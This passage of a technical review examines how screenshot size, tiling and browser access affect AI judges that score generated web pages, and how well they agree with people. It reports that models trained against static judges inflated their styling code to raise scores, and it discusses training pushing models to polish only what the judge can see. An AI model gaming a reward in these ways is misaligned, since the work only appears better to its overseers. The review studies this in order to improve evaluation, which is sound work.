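| 400×400 pixels | 0.74 | 40.88 |
| 500×500 pixels | 0.73 | 42.35 |

The best visual score came from a middle setting for the minimum block size. All the minimums tested are far below the area of a viewport tile, though actual blocks could be much larger, so the best value can't be used directly as a tile size for a judge. Block size also determines how much code the model writes at once, which wouldn't matter for judging.

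Gui and colleagues also compared two ways of reassembling the same kind of blocks. In one, software placed each block at its recorded coordinates. In the other, GPT-4o received the coordinates, the code and the original design and assembled the page itself. The pixel error was 37.53 with software and 58.29 with the model, although the visual scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. Gemini 1.5 sometimes left out whole blocks during assembly. Giving a model the coordinates therefore does not guarantee correct placement. Measuring two distant margins in the browser would be safer than asking a judge to infer from tile positions whether they line up.

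Automatic cuts can also produce poor images. For *ComUICoder*, Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had people mark 2,055 meaningful blocks on 150 complex pages, then compared several cutting methods against these markings. DCGen's method produced 3,691 blocks, of which 44 were blank, and *LaTCoder*'s produced 2,626, of which 86 were blank. Both rely on finding dividing lines in the image. Xiao and colleagues instead had a model propose the blocks and an element detector correct their edges. This produced 2,298 blocks, none of them blank, and an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for DCGen and 0.65 for *LaTCoder*. An evaluator who has only a screenshot could use such a method to cut it into sections.

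### Models that choose their own crops

A newer alternative is to let the model view the whole image first and then zoom in. Vohra and Xu tested this two-step zoom on photographs against a 3×3 grid of tiles. The zoom used about 40% as many image tokens, counting both calls to the model. Claude Haiku was about as accurate with the zoom (73.5%) as with tiles (73.7%), while Claude Sonnet was less accurate with the zoom (81.0% against 83.5%). GPT-6 Luna was 4.5 points more accurate with the zoom.

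In *Vision-as-a-Tool*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave page-writing agents full-page screenshots of complex designs and let them crop and enlarge any part with image-processing software. Results from such agents do not correspond to a fixed choice between one image and several tiles.

Zooming is riskier for a judge searching for unknown defects, because it may never zoom in on a section that looks fine when shrunk. Tiles show the judge every section at a larger size.

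## How well judges of long pages agree with people

A GPT-4o judge produced all the structural scores in *LongWebBench*. It could probably read little of the body text on most pages, but its scores still follow people's fairly closely. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators rate 100 rebuilt pages against the original screenshots, using the judge's scale from 0 to 10. The judge's overall scores correlated with the annotators' average at r = 0.83, and the rank correlation was ρ = 0.87.

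The three annotators' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.85. If all three annotators' scores varied equally, GPT-4o's correlation with a single annotator would average about 0.78. GPT-4o therefore matched a typical annotator on overall structure almost as well as another annotator did.

### Strong on page length, weaker on style

Agreement varied a good deal between the five dimensions that make up the overall score.

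| Dimension | What the judge compares | r with people |
|---|---|---|
| Page scale | total height, missing or repeated blocks | 0.92 |
| Global layout | columns, navigation, sidebars, footer | 0.77 |
| Section hierarchy | number, grouping and nesting of sections | 0.74 |
| Information density | spacing and rhythm of lists, cards and paragraphs | 0.68 |
| Visual styling | font sizes, margins, alignment, colours, shadows | 0.60 |

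The result for page scale is little evidence of how well GPT-4o reads the screenshots. The prompt gives the heights of both pages in pixels as the main reference for scoring, and sets the top score at a deviation of 5% or less. GPT-4o could therefore score page scale fairly well by comparing two numbers. Page scale is also a fifth of the overall score, so the supplied heights probably raise the overall correlation too.

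For the other dimensions, the judge had to rely on the images. Zhao and colleagues do not mention resizing the images before judging, so OpenAI's resizing rule for GPT-4o probably set their size. A ten-viewport page would then arrive at about 364×2,048 pixels, and 16-pixel text would shrink to 3 pixels high. The same text would be 6.4 pixels high on the shortest pages in the benchmark and 1 pixel high on the longest.

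Downsampling a page ten viewports long shrinks an 8-pixel margin to 1.5 pixels and a 1-pixel dividing line to a fifth of a pixel. The styling criteria cover margins and dividers, so lost detail is a plausible reason for the weak result on styling. The layout criteria separate a score of 9 from a 10 by "pixel-level width differences", but each pixel the judge receives covers more than five pixels of the page's width.

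Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the result to the subjectivity of style and to missing design information, since a screenshot doesn't include the page's fonts or spacing rules. The second reason is less convincing, because the annotators also worked from a reference screenshot and had no access to the original page's code.

Subjectivity could lower the correlation by making the human ratings noisy. If annotators correlate with one another at q, the highest correlation that even a perfect judge could reach with the average of three is

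√(3q / (1 + 2q))

When q is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.87. It falls to 0.60 only when q is about 0.16, which would mean the annotators hardly agreed about style. Zhao and colleagues report agreement between annotators only for total scores, so such low agreement is possible, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain the result. Subjectivity could also explain it if the annotators share a taste that GPT-4o lacks, which the formula doesn't rule out.

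Some of the gap may also be statistical. When the models received whole screenshots, their average scores ranged from 1.9 to 7.0 for page scale but only from 3.5 to 6.4 for styling. Correlations tend to be lower when the pages differ less. With 100 pages, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.46 to 0.72, so the difference from information density could be due to chance.

The styling figure is for a combined score, with 80% from GPT-4o and 20% from DINO, a separate vision model that measures how similar two images are. Zhao and colleagues chose these weights because they gave the best agreement with people, so GPT-4o's styling scores alone presumably agreed less well.

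Splitting the 100 pages by length would help to separate the explanations. If lost detail is the cause, agreement on styling should be clearly worse at 20 viewports than at four. Differences in taste shouldn't depend much on page length.

### Why a second judge is weak confirmation

To check that the scores didn't depend on GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 rebuilt pages from four models, using the same prompt. The two judges' average scores for those models correlated at r = 0.992, and the judges ranked five of the six pairs of models in the same order.

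This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but two judges can agree because they miss the same things. If both overlook misaligned cards on long pages, for example, neither deducts points for them, so their scores stay close however many such cards each model produces.

The two judges quite likely miss some of the same details, since both received whole pages. At Google's default of about 1,120 tokens per image, each token on a ten-viewport page would cover a square about 136 pixels wide. Some of the judges' agreement may also come from following the same instructions to ignore differences in wording and in the content of images.

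Averaging makes the correlation look stronger still, since each model's score is an average over 25 pages if the sample was evenly divided. In the main results, InternVL3-78B and Qwen3-VL-235B scored well below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Any reasonable judge would reproduce that gap, which is enough to produce a high correlation across only four models. The judges disagreed only about the order of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores in this test were 0.03 points apart.

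### Studies that change what the judge sees

Three other studies compare judges with people while varying the evidence the judges see. *WebVR* tests judges with code, video or both. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares code and screenshots, and also tests an agent that operates the page. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of screenshots taken at different moments.

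| Study | Capture | What people judged | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | full-page image, 1920 pixels wide | rebuilt page against a reference screenshot | r = 0.83 on 100 pages |
| *WebVR* | 2560×1440 video of scrolling and hovering | two pages against a reference video | 96% of 50 comparisons |
| Li and colleagues | initial screenshot, dimensions not given | two live pages | 70.3% of 654 pairs |
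| *ArtifactsBench* | up to three screenshots at 1024×768 | outputs of six models, format not stated | 91.0% of pairs from 280 tasks |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the judges, because the studies use different pages and measures, and Li and colleagues include ties, which are hard to match. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

### Video, code and a rubric

The recordings in *WebVR* are the closest of the three to tiling, because each frame of a scrolling video shows one viewport. Five interface-design experts chose which of two generated pages better matched a reference video. The table shows how often, on average, three model judges made the same choice as the experts.

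| Evidence | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video only | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

Agreement depended more on the rubric, a list of 32 to 248 yes-or-no checks for each page, than on the evidence, which changed agreement by at most 10 percentage points. Adding code to the video increased agreement for all three judges when they had the rubric, but reduced it for two of them when they didn't. The value of extra tiles could also depend on whether the judge has a rubric.

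The best judge, Kimi K2.5, matched people's choices in 48 of 50 cases when given code, video and the rubric. This is the 96% in the earlier table, and its 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 99%. With video alone, Kimi K2.5 matched 43.

*WebVR* reports that judges given only the video had trouble separating the strongest models, and attributes this to the judges' limited perception of fine detail. Shrunken frames could also contribute. The videos were recorded at 2560×1440, but a judge's software may shrink each frame or skip most of them. The study doesn't test frame size, so it can't distinguish the effect of shrinking from that of limited perception.

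### Static screenshots against live pages

Li and colleagues selected pairs of pages from WebDev Arena, keeping only requests that involved substantial interaction. Two annotators with software-engineering backgrounds used the live pages, guided by a rubric. They were told to judge actual use, not just appearance, and generally to put working functions before looks. The model judges received code, an initial screenshot or both.

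The table shows the judge's agreement with people when it compared two pages directly. Always choosing the second page would have matched people's choices on 42% of the pairs.

| Judge | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
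| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

Adding the screenshot to the code improved agreement by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and some of those gains could be due to chance. When the judges graded each page separately, the screenshot lowered agreement for three of the five models.

The small gain could reflect poor images, tasks that can't be judged from images, or code that already contains much of the same information, so it doesn't establish that image quality hardly matters. Even a sharp initial screenshot can't show whether a game works or a form submits, and the annotators gave priority to those things. Li and colleagues don't give the screenshot's dimensions in their account of the experiments, so readers can't calculate how much detail the judges received.

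An agent that could click and scroll agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, while GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% when it also graded pages separately with a rubric. Combining the two raised agreement only to 66.2%.

A further test of 502 individual tasks suggests why. When the agent reported that a function worked, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4.1 reading the code. But it recognized only 70% of the working functions, compared with 90% for GPT-4.1, because it sometimes failed to operate the page and reported the function as broken. Seeing more of a page helps only if the judge can handle the extra material, which was also true for the models that misread tiles.

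People also disagree with each other. Before Li and colleagues introduced the rubric, their two annotators agreed with each other on 65% of 100 pairs and with the original WebDev Arena voters on 53%. Excluding ties, agreement rose to 91% and 77%. The judge that Sansford and colleagues tested agreed with 76% of WebDev Arena votes when draws were excluded, which may be close to what an expert would achieve, although the pairs were different.

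### Several moments of one viewport

In *ArtifactsBench*, the judge receives screenshots taken before, during and after a scripted interaction. The extra screenshots show the page at more moments but don't show more of it. Most input limits discussed earlier would leave a 1024×768 screenshot at full size, but it would cover only a tenth of a page 7,680 pixels tall. Many of the tasks are games, graphics and small tools that may fit in one window.

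Zhang and colleagues compared the judges with front-end engineers who scored six models' outputs for each of 280 tasks, which gives 15 pairs per task and up to 4,200 in total. Moving from one screenshot to several raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the engineers from 87.1% to 91.0% and o4-mini's from 76.3% to 79.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 68.1% to 71.3%, but it had reached 72.4% with no image. Its weaker vision may explain why adding screenshots lowered its agreement.

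A second comparison gives a rough idea of how much this kind of agreement depends on visual detail. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro either the screenshots or written descriptions of them, without the model's answer, including its code. Agreement was 74.9% with the screenshots and 70.6% with the descriptions. The descriptions leave out nearly all fine visual detail, such as small differences in spacing, yet agreement was only about 4 points lower.

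The model that wrote the descriptions had seen the images and may have mentioned the faults that mattered most. Even so, a judge can apparently rank many pairs of pages as people do without seeing small details. These figures can't be combined with the earlier ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's agreement without images is 72.4% in one comparison and 61.8% in the other, which suggests that the test conditions differed.

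### How high agreement can hide missed defects

Suppose people's scores depend on two independent things. Large differences, such as missing sections and broken layouts, contribute a standard deviation of 2 points. Small defects contribute 0.5. A judge that scores the large differences perfectly and sees none of the small defects would correlate with people at

2 / √(2² + 0.5²) = 0.97

Even if the small defects contributed a full point, a judge that missed them all would still reach a correlation of 0.89. A judge with an overall correlation of 0.83 could therefore still be missing every misaligned label and slightly wrong font size. In the planted-defect test by Wang and colleagues, a full-page judge missed about half the defects.

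The same judge's correlation would be much lower on a set of similar pages, falling to 0.45 if large differences contributed only 0.25 points. A validation sample that mixes weak and strong models can therefore overstate how well the judge will distinguish between several attempts by one model, which a training reward often has to do.

Rankings of models can hide even more of a judge's errors, because errors on single pages partly cancel out when scores are averaged. *ArtifactsBench* ranks models much as WebDev Arena's voters do, with 94.4% consistency on a measure based on differences in rank, but each model's score is an average over up to 1,825 tasks.

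Agreement rates also depend on how common each answer is. Zhao and colleagues separately checked an automatic verifier that decides whether each step of an interaction worked, and it agreed with people on 89% of 455 steps. In the main results, the verifier passed 60% to 88% of steps, depending on the model that built the page. If people passed steps at similar rates, a verifier that passed every step would also agree with them often. The share of failed steps that the verifier caught would be more informative.

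### People and judges look at different things

A judge that reads a screenshot correctly can still rate a page far higher than people who use the live page would, because a screenshot doesn't show whether the page's interactions work. In *WebRISE*, pages that one model wrote from structured text requirements scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality, but only 15.5% of the required interactions worked.

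People scroll through a long page one screenful at a time, at a readable size, and have to remember the top when they reach the bottom. They may therefore be more likely than a judge given a single shrunken capture to spot a typo, but less likely to notice that the page is twice as long as it should be.

People may also miss defects. Someone who spends a minute on a page may not notice that one card sits 4 pixels too low, and a judge that correctly reports it will then disagree with that person. Better images could therefore make a judge more accurate while leaving its agreement with people unchanged or even lowering it. Testing with planted defects avoids this problem because the right answer doesn't depend on what a rater noticed.

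### The missing comparison

No published study appears to change only the size or tiling of web-page screenshots and measure the effect on a judge's agreement with people. The studies above change the type of evidence, the number of moments shown or the instructions, so evaluators cannot use them to estimate how much a shrunken full-page capture lowers agreement compared with full-size tiles.

The 100 pages that people have already rated for *LongWebBench* would be a good starting point. A researcher could keep the prompt fixed and have a judge with higher input limits than GPT-4o score them under the image treatments proposed earlier for planted defects. Results by page length and by dimension would be more useful than the overall correlation, since the results for page scale should hardly change but those for styling might change a lot.

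New raters could help separate the effect of lost detail from differences in taste. One group would see the pages at full size and another only the 364×2,048 versions. If the second group's styling scores also drifted from the first group's, the shrinking would be the cause. If people could still judge style from the smaller images, the problem would lie in how the model reads them or in its standard for good style.

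A sample of 100 is large enough to detect a big effect but not a small one. If agreement on styling rose from 0.60 to 0.75, and the two versions of the judge correlated at 0.8, the improvement would be clearly significant. A rise in overall agreement from 0.83 to 0.87 would just miss significance, even if the two versions correlated at 0.9.

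## What benchmarks and training rewards show their judges

Many judges score web pages from a full-page screenshot, but published descriptions often omit the image's size when it reaches the model. This makes benchmark scores hard to reproduce. The omission matters even more in training, where a model learns to improve whatever its judge can see.

### Practice in five systems

The table includes two benchmarks not yet described. *FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on designing web pages, answering questions about them and writing their code. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,526 tasks in which models write, edit or repair pages. The *Vision2Web* row gives the settings Dou and colleagues used when they ran that benchmark.

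| Judge | Date | Model | Images | Viewport and resizing | Code or text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebCoder*, fidelity | 2026 | GLM-5V-Turbo | full-page reference and full rendered page | tasks set a width of 1440 px; resizing not stated | none |
| *WebCoder*, reference-free | 2026 | GLM-5V-Turbo | one image of the finished page | tasks set a width of 1440 px; resizing not stated | task text, when available |
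| Qwen Team, rubric judge | 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max or Qwen3.7-Plus | first viewport, full page, expanded page | neither given with the judge or its prompts | source code, request, checklist, browser errors |
| *FullFront* | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | reference and rendered page | neither given in the metric's definition or prompt | none |
| *Vision2Web* | 2026 | GLM-4.6V | page screenshots and reference designs | neither given by Dou and colleagues | not described |
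| *WebCompass*, editing and repair | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | page before and after the change; for repairs, also the correct result | method section gives no size | source code, the change, logs, instructions |
| *WebCompass*, new pages | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | live page in a browser | method section gives no size | page structure, browser errors, test results |

None of these descriptions mentions cutting the page into tiles, which *AUV-Bench* and *OpenSkillEval* both do.

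A judge can mistake a difference in how two screenshots were captured for an error by the model that wrote the page. When Dou and colleagues ran *Vision2Web* on a six-page shop site, the judge marked down one product page for a header and share buttons that the cropped reference image didn't show, though this is only one page.

The judge in *FullFront* returns ten scores from 0 to 10, including one for alignment and spacing and one for text accuracy. It returns only the numbers, so readers can't tell which part of the page lowered a score. Sun and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on their multiple-choice questions about the position, size and style of page elements. It answered 48% correctly on real pages and 43% on synthetic ones, while human experts scored 97% and 96% on a smaller set. The model may therefore miss many of the details it has to score, whatever the size of the image.

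For editing and repair tasks in *WebCompass*, the code given to the judge could make up for a poor image. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is in Anthropic's standard tier, so a full-page capture of the seven-viewport example page would reach it with 3.3-pixel text. But it also receives the code that the model changed and, for repairs, the correct change. It can often check the code for a wrong colour or a missing attribute without seeing the error on the page.

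### An instruction to compare from top to bottom

In *WebCoder*, the judge's score is part of a training reward:

R = G × (0.6 × D + 0.4 × J)

G is 1 if the page builds, opens and renders, and 0 otherwise. D comes from automatic checks, which for reproduction tasks compare the page's pixels with the reference's. J is the judge's score, with weights of 0.30 for visual fidelity, 0.24 for coverage of the reference's content, 0.22 for layout, 0.14 for rendering health and 0.10 for matching text. A separate penalty applies when the model runs out of time.

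Dou and colleagues warn the fidelity judge in its prompt that the reference may be a very long screenshot, and tell it to compare sections from top to bottom instead of judging only the first viewport. If a page stops after the opening section, the judge must give it one of the two lowest coverage levels, however polished that section is.

This instruction can correct a judge's failure to attend to visible defects. A judge may base its judgment on an attractive banner even when the image shows that the lower half of the page is missing. Missing sections are large enough to remain visible after heavy downsampling, so a judge that checks for them should usually detect them.

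The instruction can't restore detail that resizing has removed. Dou and colleagues don't give GLM-5V-Turbo's input limits, but for comparison, Alibaba's default limit would shrink 16-pixel text on the 5,102-pixel-tall reference page to 9.6 pixels. On a page three times as long, the text would shrink to 5.5 pixels and a 1-pixel border to a third of a pixel. A judge could check that longer page section by section, as instructed, and still miss the border.

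The coverage penalty for stopping early is also fairly small. Dropping from the best coverage level to the worst lowers the reward by 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. The pixel comparison probably lowers it more, since most of the reference then has nothing to be compared with.

Dou and colleagues seem to know that a full-page image is not enough for fine detail. They instruct the model that writes the pages to crop each section from the reference and from its own screenshot and compare the crops, since borders, corner radii, font weight and spacing require a closer look. The judge gets no such crops, so the writing model may fix details that the judge can't see.

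They also publish scores for the best and worst of several attempts at one page, and these scores suggest how little the judge can contribute. The worst attempt stretched a picture of a phone, widened the gaps between sections and made the page about 18% longer.

| Attempt | Pixel comparison | Judge's grade for visual fidelity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.920 | 1.00 | 0.952 |
| Worst | 0.659 | 0.75 | 0.765 |

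The worst attempt's reward is only possible if the judge also gave it full marks for layout, although that criterion covers the spacing between sections. The judge's scores therefore account for 0.03 of the 0.187-point difference, and the pixel comparison accounts for the rest. The full marks seem more likely to come from a lenient judge, or a scale with only five levels, than from shrinking the screenshot, because a page that is 18% too long still looks too long when it is small.

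The reference-free judge has no instruction about long pages. Software checks the page's structure for the required sections, which makes up 60% of the reward. The judge may give the top level only to pages where it cannot name an improvement. Fewer flaws are visible in a blurred image, so this rule might favour long pages with small flaws.

### A sharp view of the top and a shrunken view of the rest

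The rubric judge in *The Verification Horizon* receives two or three images of a page. The first shows the page as a visitor would first see it, and the second shows the full page. If the page hides content in tabs, carousels or collapsible panels, a third image shows it with everything opened. The judge also receives the complete source code and a prompt that describes each image and lists any browser errors. It gives each item on a checklist a score from 0 to 10.

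The first viewport therefore appears at least twice, and one of those views is probably much sharper. The Qwen Team don't report image sizes for the judge. If they used a 1920×1080 viewport and Alibaba's default limit, 16-pixel text on the example page would keep its full size in the first image but shrink to 6.8 pixels in the full-page image. If opening the hidden panels stretched the page to 10,000 pixels, text in the third image would be 5.9 pixels high. A slightly misaligned button would then be easier to spot in the banner than in the pricing table.

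The source code partly makes up for this. A judge can look up a font size or colour for any section, however far down the page. Overlap between elements is much harder to work out from code, because it depends on how the browser lays out everything around them. The checklist contains 25.9 items on average, and about 26% concern appearance or layout, so roughly seven items per page depend mainly on the images.

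The Qwen Team tell the judge in their default prompt to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. If the judge can't make out a section further down the page, this rule could lower the page's score, while the rule for top marks in *WebCoder* could raise it.

### When the score trains the model

Scores from rendered pages now guide several training systems. According to Dou and colleagues, UI2Code^N and VisRefiner refine pages using feedback from their renderings, WebGen-Agent uses screenshot scores to reward individual steps, and ReLook trains a model to revise pages with a multimodal critic.

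*WebCoder* uses a method called GRPO, in which the model makes eight attempts at each task. The training software compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training algorithm then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose two attempts differ only in the alignment of the footer, and the judge's image is too small to show it. They get the same score when they should get different ones, so the model learns nothing about footers from the judge. If all eight attempts look the same to the judge and pass the automatic checks equally well, their scores differ only through random variation in grading. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales this noise up to the size of a normal training signal.

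Training is therefore likely to shift the model's effort toward what the judge can see. A judge that receives only the first viewport doesn't reward anything below it. A judge that receives a single shrunken image of the page rewards including every section, with the right colours and headings, but not small text or careful spacing. If the judge also receives a sharp image of the first viewport, it rewards fine detail at the top of the page, while the rest only needs to be roughly complete. These are expectations based on how the training works, and other factors also affect the result.

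In the best-documented case of a model exploiting a web-page judge, the Qwen Team trained models with three kinds of judge. Models trained with static judges, which see code and fixed screenshots, wrote longer and longer styling and script code to raise their scores. Models trained with an interactive judge, which watches the page in use, scored higher on test tasks, and their output length stayed stable. The Qwen Team attributes this to the interactive judge basing its reward on how the page behaves instead of on its source code. That can't be the full explanation, because the interactive judge receives the source code too.

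The evidence for pages that are polished at the top and thin below is weaker. Dou and colleagues warn against such pages in both the judge's prompt and the tasks, where they tell the model not to deliver only the first viewport. They had presumably seen these pages or expected them, but they don't report how often the pages occurred or whether training made them more common.

The lower half of a page can also be thin for other reasons. GPT-4o wrote short pages in *LongWebBench* at least partly because of its output limit, and it was not being trained on a judge's scores. The model in *WebCoder* has about 120 tool calls per task and may run out if it starts by perfecting the banner. To tell these causes apart, a researcher could save pages from several stages of training and score each viewport separately at full size. If the gap in scores between the first viewport and the rest grew when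 the reward used a crop, but not when it used tiles, the reward would be the likely cause.

Automatic checks reduce the incentive but don't eliminate it. A page with only a banner fails the pixel comparison in reproduction tasks and the section check in generation tasks. However, the section check looks for keywords and counts items, so a pricing section with the right words and number of cards could pass even if it looked careless. The judge is supposed to catch this, but it may have only a small image of the section.

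### Why repeated grading can't recover lost detail

Dou and colleagues cut the standard deviation of their judge's grades from 0.074 to 0.019 by taking the median of three. Taking the median of five lowered it by only another 7%.

If the errors were normally distributed, taking the median of three grades would reduce the standard deviation by about a third, but it fell by almost three quarters. The judge probably gave similar grades most of the time and was occasionally far off, and a median of three discards a single outlier.

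Repeated grading measures only how much the judge disagrees with itself. If every grading shares an error b, for example because resizing has blurred a crooked label, and random variation adds s, the typical total error is

√(b² + s²)

If shrinking the screenshot makes the judge score a page 0.10 too high, the total error is 0.124 with one grading and 0.102 with the median of three. More gradings would bring the error closer to 0.10, but not below it.

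Very close agreement between repeated grades of the same image can be misleading, because a judge that detects nothing wrong will grade it consistently. Scattered grades are a little more informative, since a judge that can't read something may guess differently each time. To measure the error these grades share, the evaluator has to change the image, for example by grading the same page from full-size tiles and comparing the average scores.

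Dou and colleagues also found that rewards within groups of attempts at the same task had a standard deviation of 0.078, while the judge's noise contributed about 0.008. They conclude that real differences between attempts drive the training. That holds for the reward as a whole, but 60% of it comes from automatic checks, which produced most of the difference in the example with the stretched phone picture. The spread of the judge's own scores within each group would be a better test of what the judge adds.

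### Judges that operate a browser

A judge that controls a browser can scroll, click and take new screenshots as needed. As with viewport tiles, the text size in them does not depend on page length.

Lei and colleagues judge new pages with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to a browser. The judge first writes a checklist, which it can't change later. It then works through the page, records screenshots and browser errors, and writes small test programs to check how elements behave. Lei and colleagues discard any score without recorded evidence.

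A judge that operates a browser can also measure the page directly. One task in Dou and colleagues' benchmark required a block no taller than 1,400 pixels, with its five parts in two rows. The judge measured the block at 1,613 pixels and found one card 451 pixels out of line with its neighbour. Resizing rules don't affect these measurements because they are taken on the page itself.

The main drawback is cost. In *WebCompass*, judging one task with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.66 on average, compared with $2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed less well with people. At the Opus price, scoring one model on the benchmark's 326 tasks for new pages would cost about $1,500. The seven full-size tiles priced earlier cost about 7.5 cents per page, but that figure is for a newer model and covers only the images.

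*WebCoder* scores 128 attempts at every training step, which would cost almost $600 at $4.66 each. The Qwen Team rejected a full browser agent as a training judge because of its cost and because one wrong step can lead to others. Instead, a model plans all the clicks and scrolls in advance, software carries them out and records the screen, and the judge scores a sample of frames together with the code. This is cheaper, but the judge sees only the parts of the page that the plan visits and the sampled frames capture.

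The choice of actions affected the scores even though the pages stayed the same. The Qwen Team gave the planner the evaluation checklist so that it could visit the relevant parts of the page. Claude Opus 4.7's rating then rose from 1,517 to 1,532, and that of an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max rose from 1,483 to 1,499. These ratings work like chess ratings, with the middle model set at 1,500. Repeated runs varied by about 5 to 11 points, and each figure is apparently an average of five runs, so the increase is probably real. It is nearly half the original 34-point gap between the two models.

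Seeing one viewport at a time also makes distant parts of a page harder to compare. To catch the mismatched card corners described earlier, the judge has to keep the first screenshot until it reaches the second. Dou and colleagues' judge checks 22 to 33 items per task, with at least one screenshot or observation for each. At one 1920×1080 screenshot per item, 33 items would need about 89,000 visual tokens on Claude's high-resolution tier, not counting page structure or test output.

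Agents often shorten their history as it grows. The page-writing agent in *WebCoder* first cuts long tool results and then replaces older history with a summary. A judge that did the same might keep a note that the first cards "looked consistent" but lose the screenshot. Dou and colleagues don't report testing their judge for this. Sending the judge a full-page overview at the end, or having it measure the corners in the browser, would make it rely less on its earlier history.

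Repeating a browser session is more informative than grading one image again, because the judge can take a different route through the page. Dou and colleagues ran three separate sessions on 77 finished tasks and compared 999 checklist items. The grades were identical for 89.8% of the items, differed by one level out of four for 8.8%, and differed by more for 1.4%. All three sessions used the same model and checklist, so they could still miss the same problems.

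### What a paper needs to report

To reproduce a score, another researcher has to be able to recreate the images as the judge received them. That requires more than the name of the judge and the words "full-page screenshot":

- **Capture:** the viewport's width and height, the device scale factor, any cap on height, whether the tool scrolled through the page first, and how it handled fixed menus. *WebCoder* gives page widths and reference sizes, but not the scale factor of the rendered screenshots.
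- **Images sent:** their number, order, labels and pixel dimensions, the file format and compression, and the height and overlap of any tiles.
- **Images received:** the dimensions after the provider's resizing, or the image token counts if the provider doesn't publish its rules.
- **Judge:** the exact model version, the company hosting it, the image-detail setting and the date. In *FullFront*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pages from the three best models about 0.4 points above people on a 10-point scale, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored them about 0.8 below. Changing the judge alone would move those scores by 1.2 points.
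- **Other input:** the full prompt, and any source code, page heights or extracted text, including whether the evaluator shortened them.
- **Scoring:** the number of gradings per page and the rule for combining them. Lei and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which brings nine perfect items and one failed item out of ten points down to 0.53, where an ordinary mean would give 0.90.
- **Failures:** how many captures were blank, incomplete or too large for the model, and what score those pages received.
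- **Browser sessions:** the tools available, the limit on steps, how many frames the judge received and what happened to older screenshots.

Page heights belong in the report too, and scores grouped by height would let readers see whether the longest pages behave differently.

Evaluators should also publish a few of the exact images the judge received and check that images arrive at all. In one *WebCoder* training run, the page-writing model repeatedly cropped its reference and opened the crops, but received only a notice that the image had been left out. Its final page still contained the starter template and earned a reward of 0.031. A judge that received the same notice might return a score without having seen the image.
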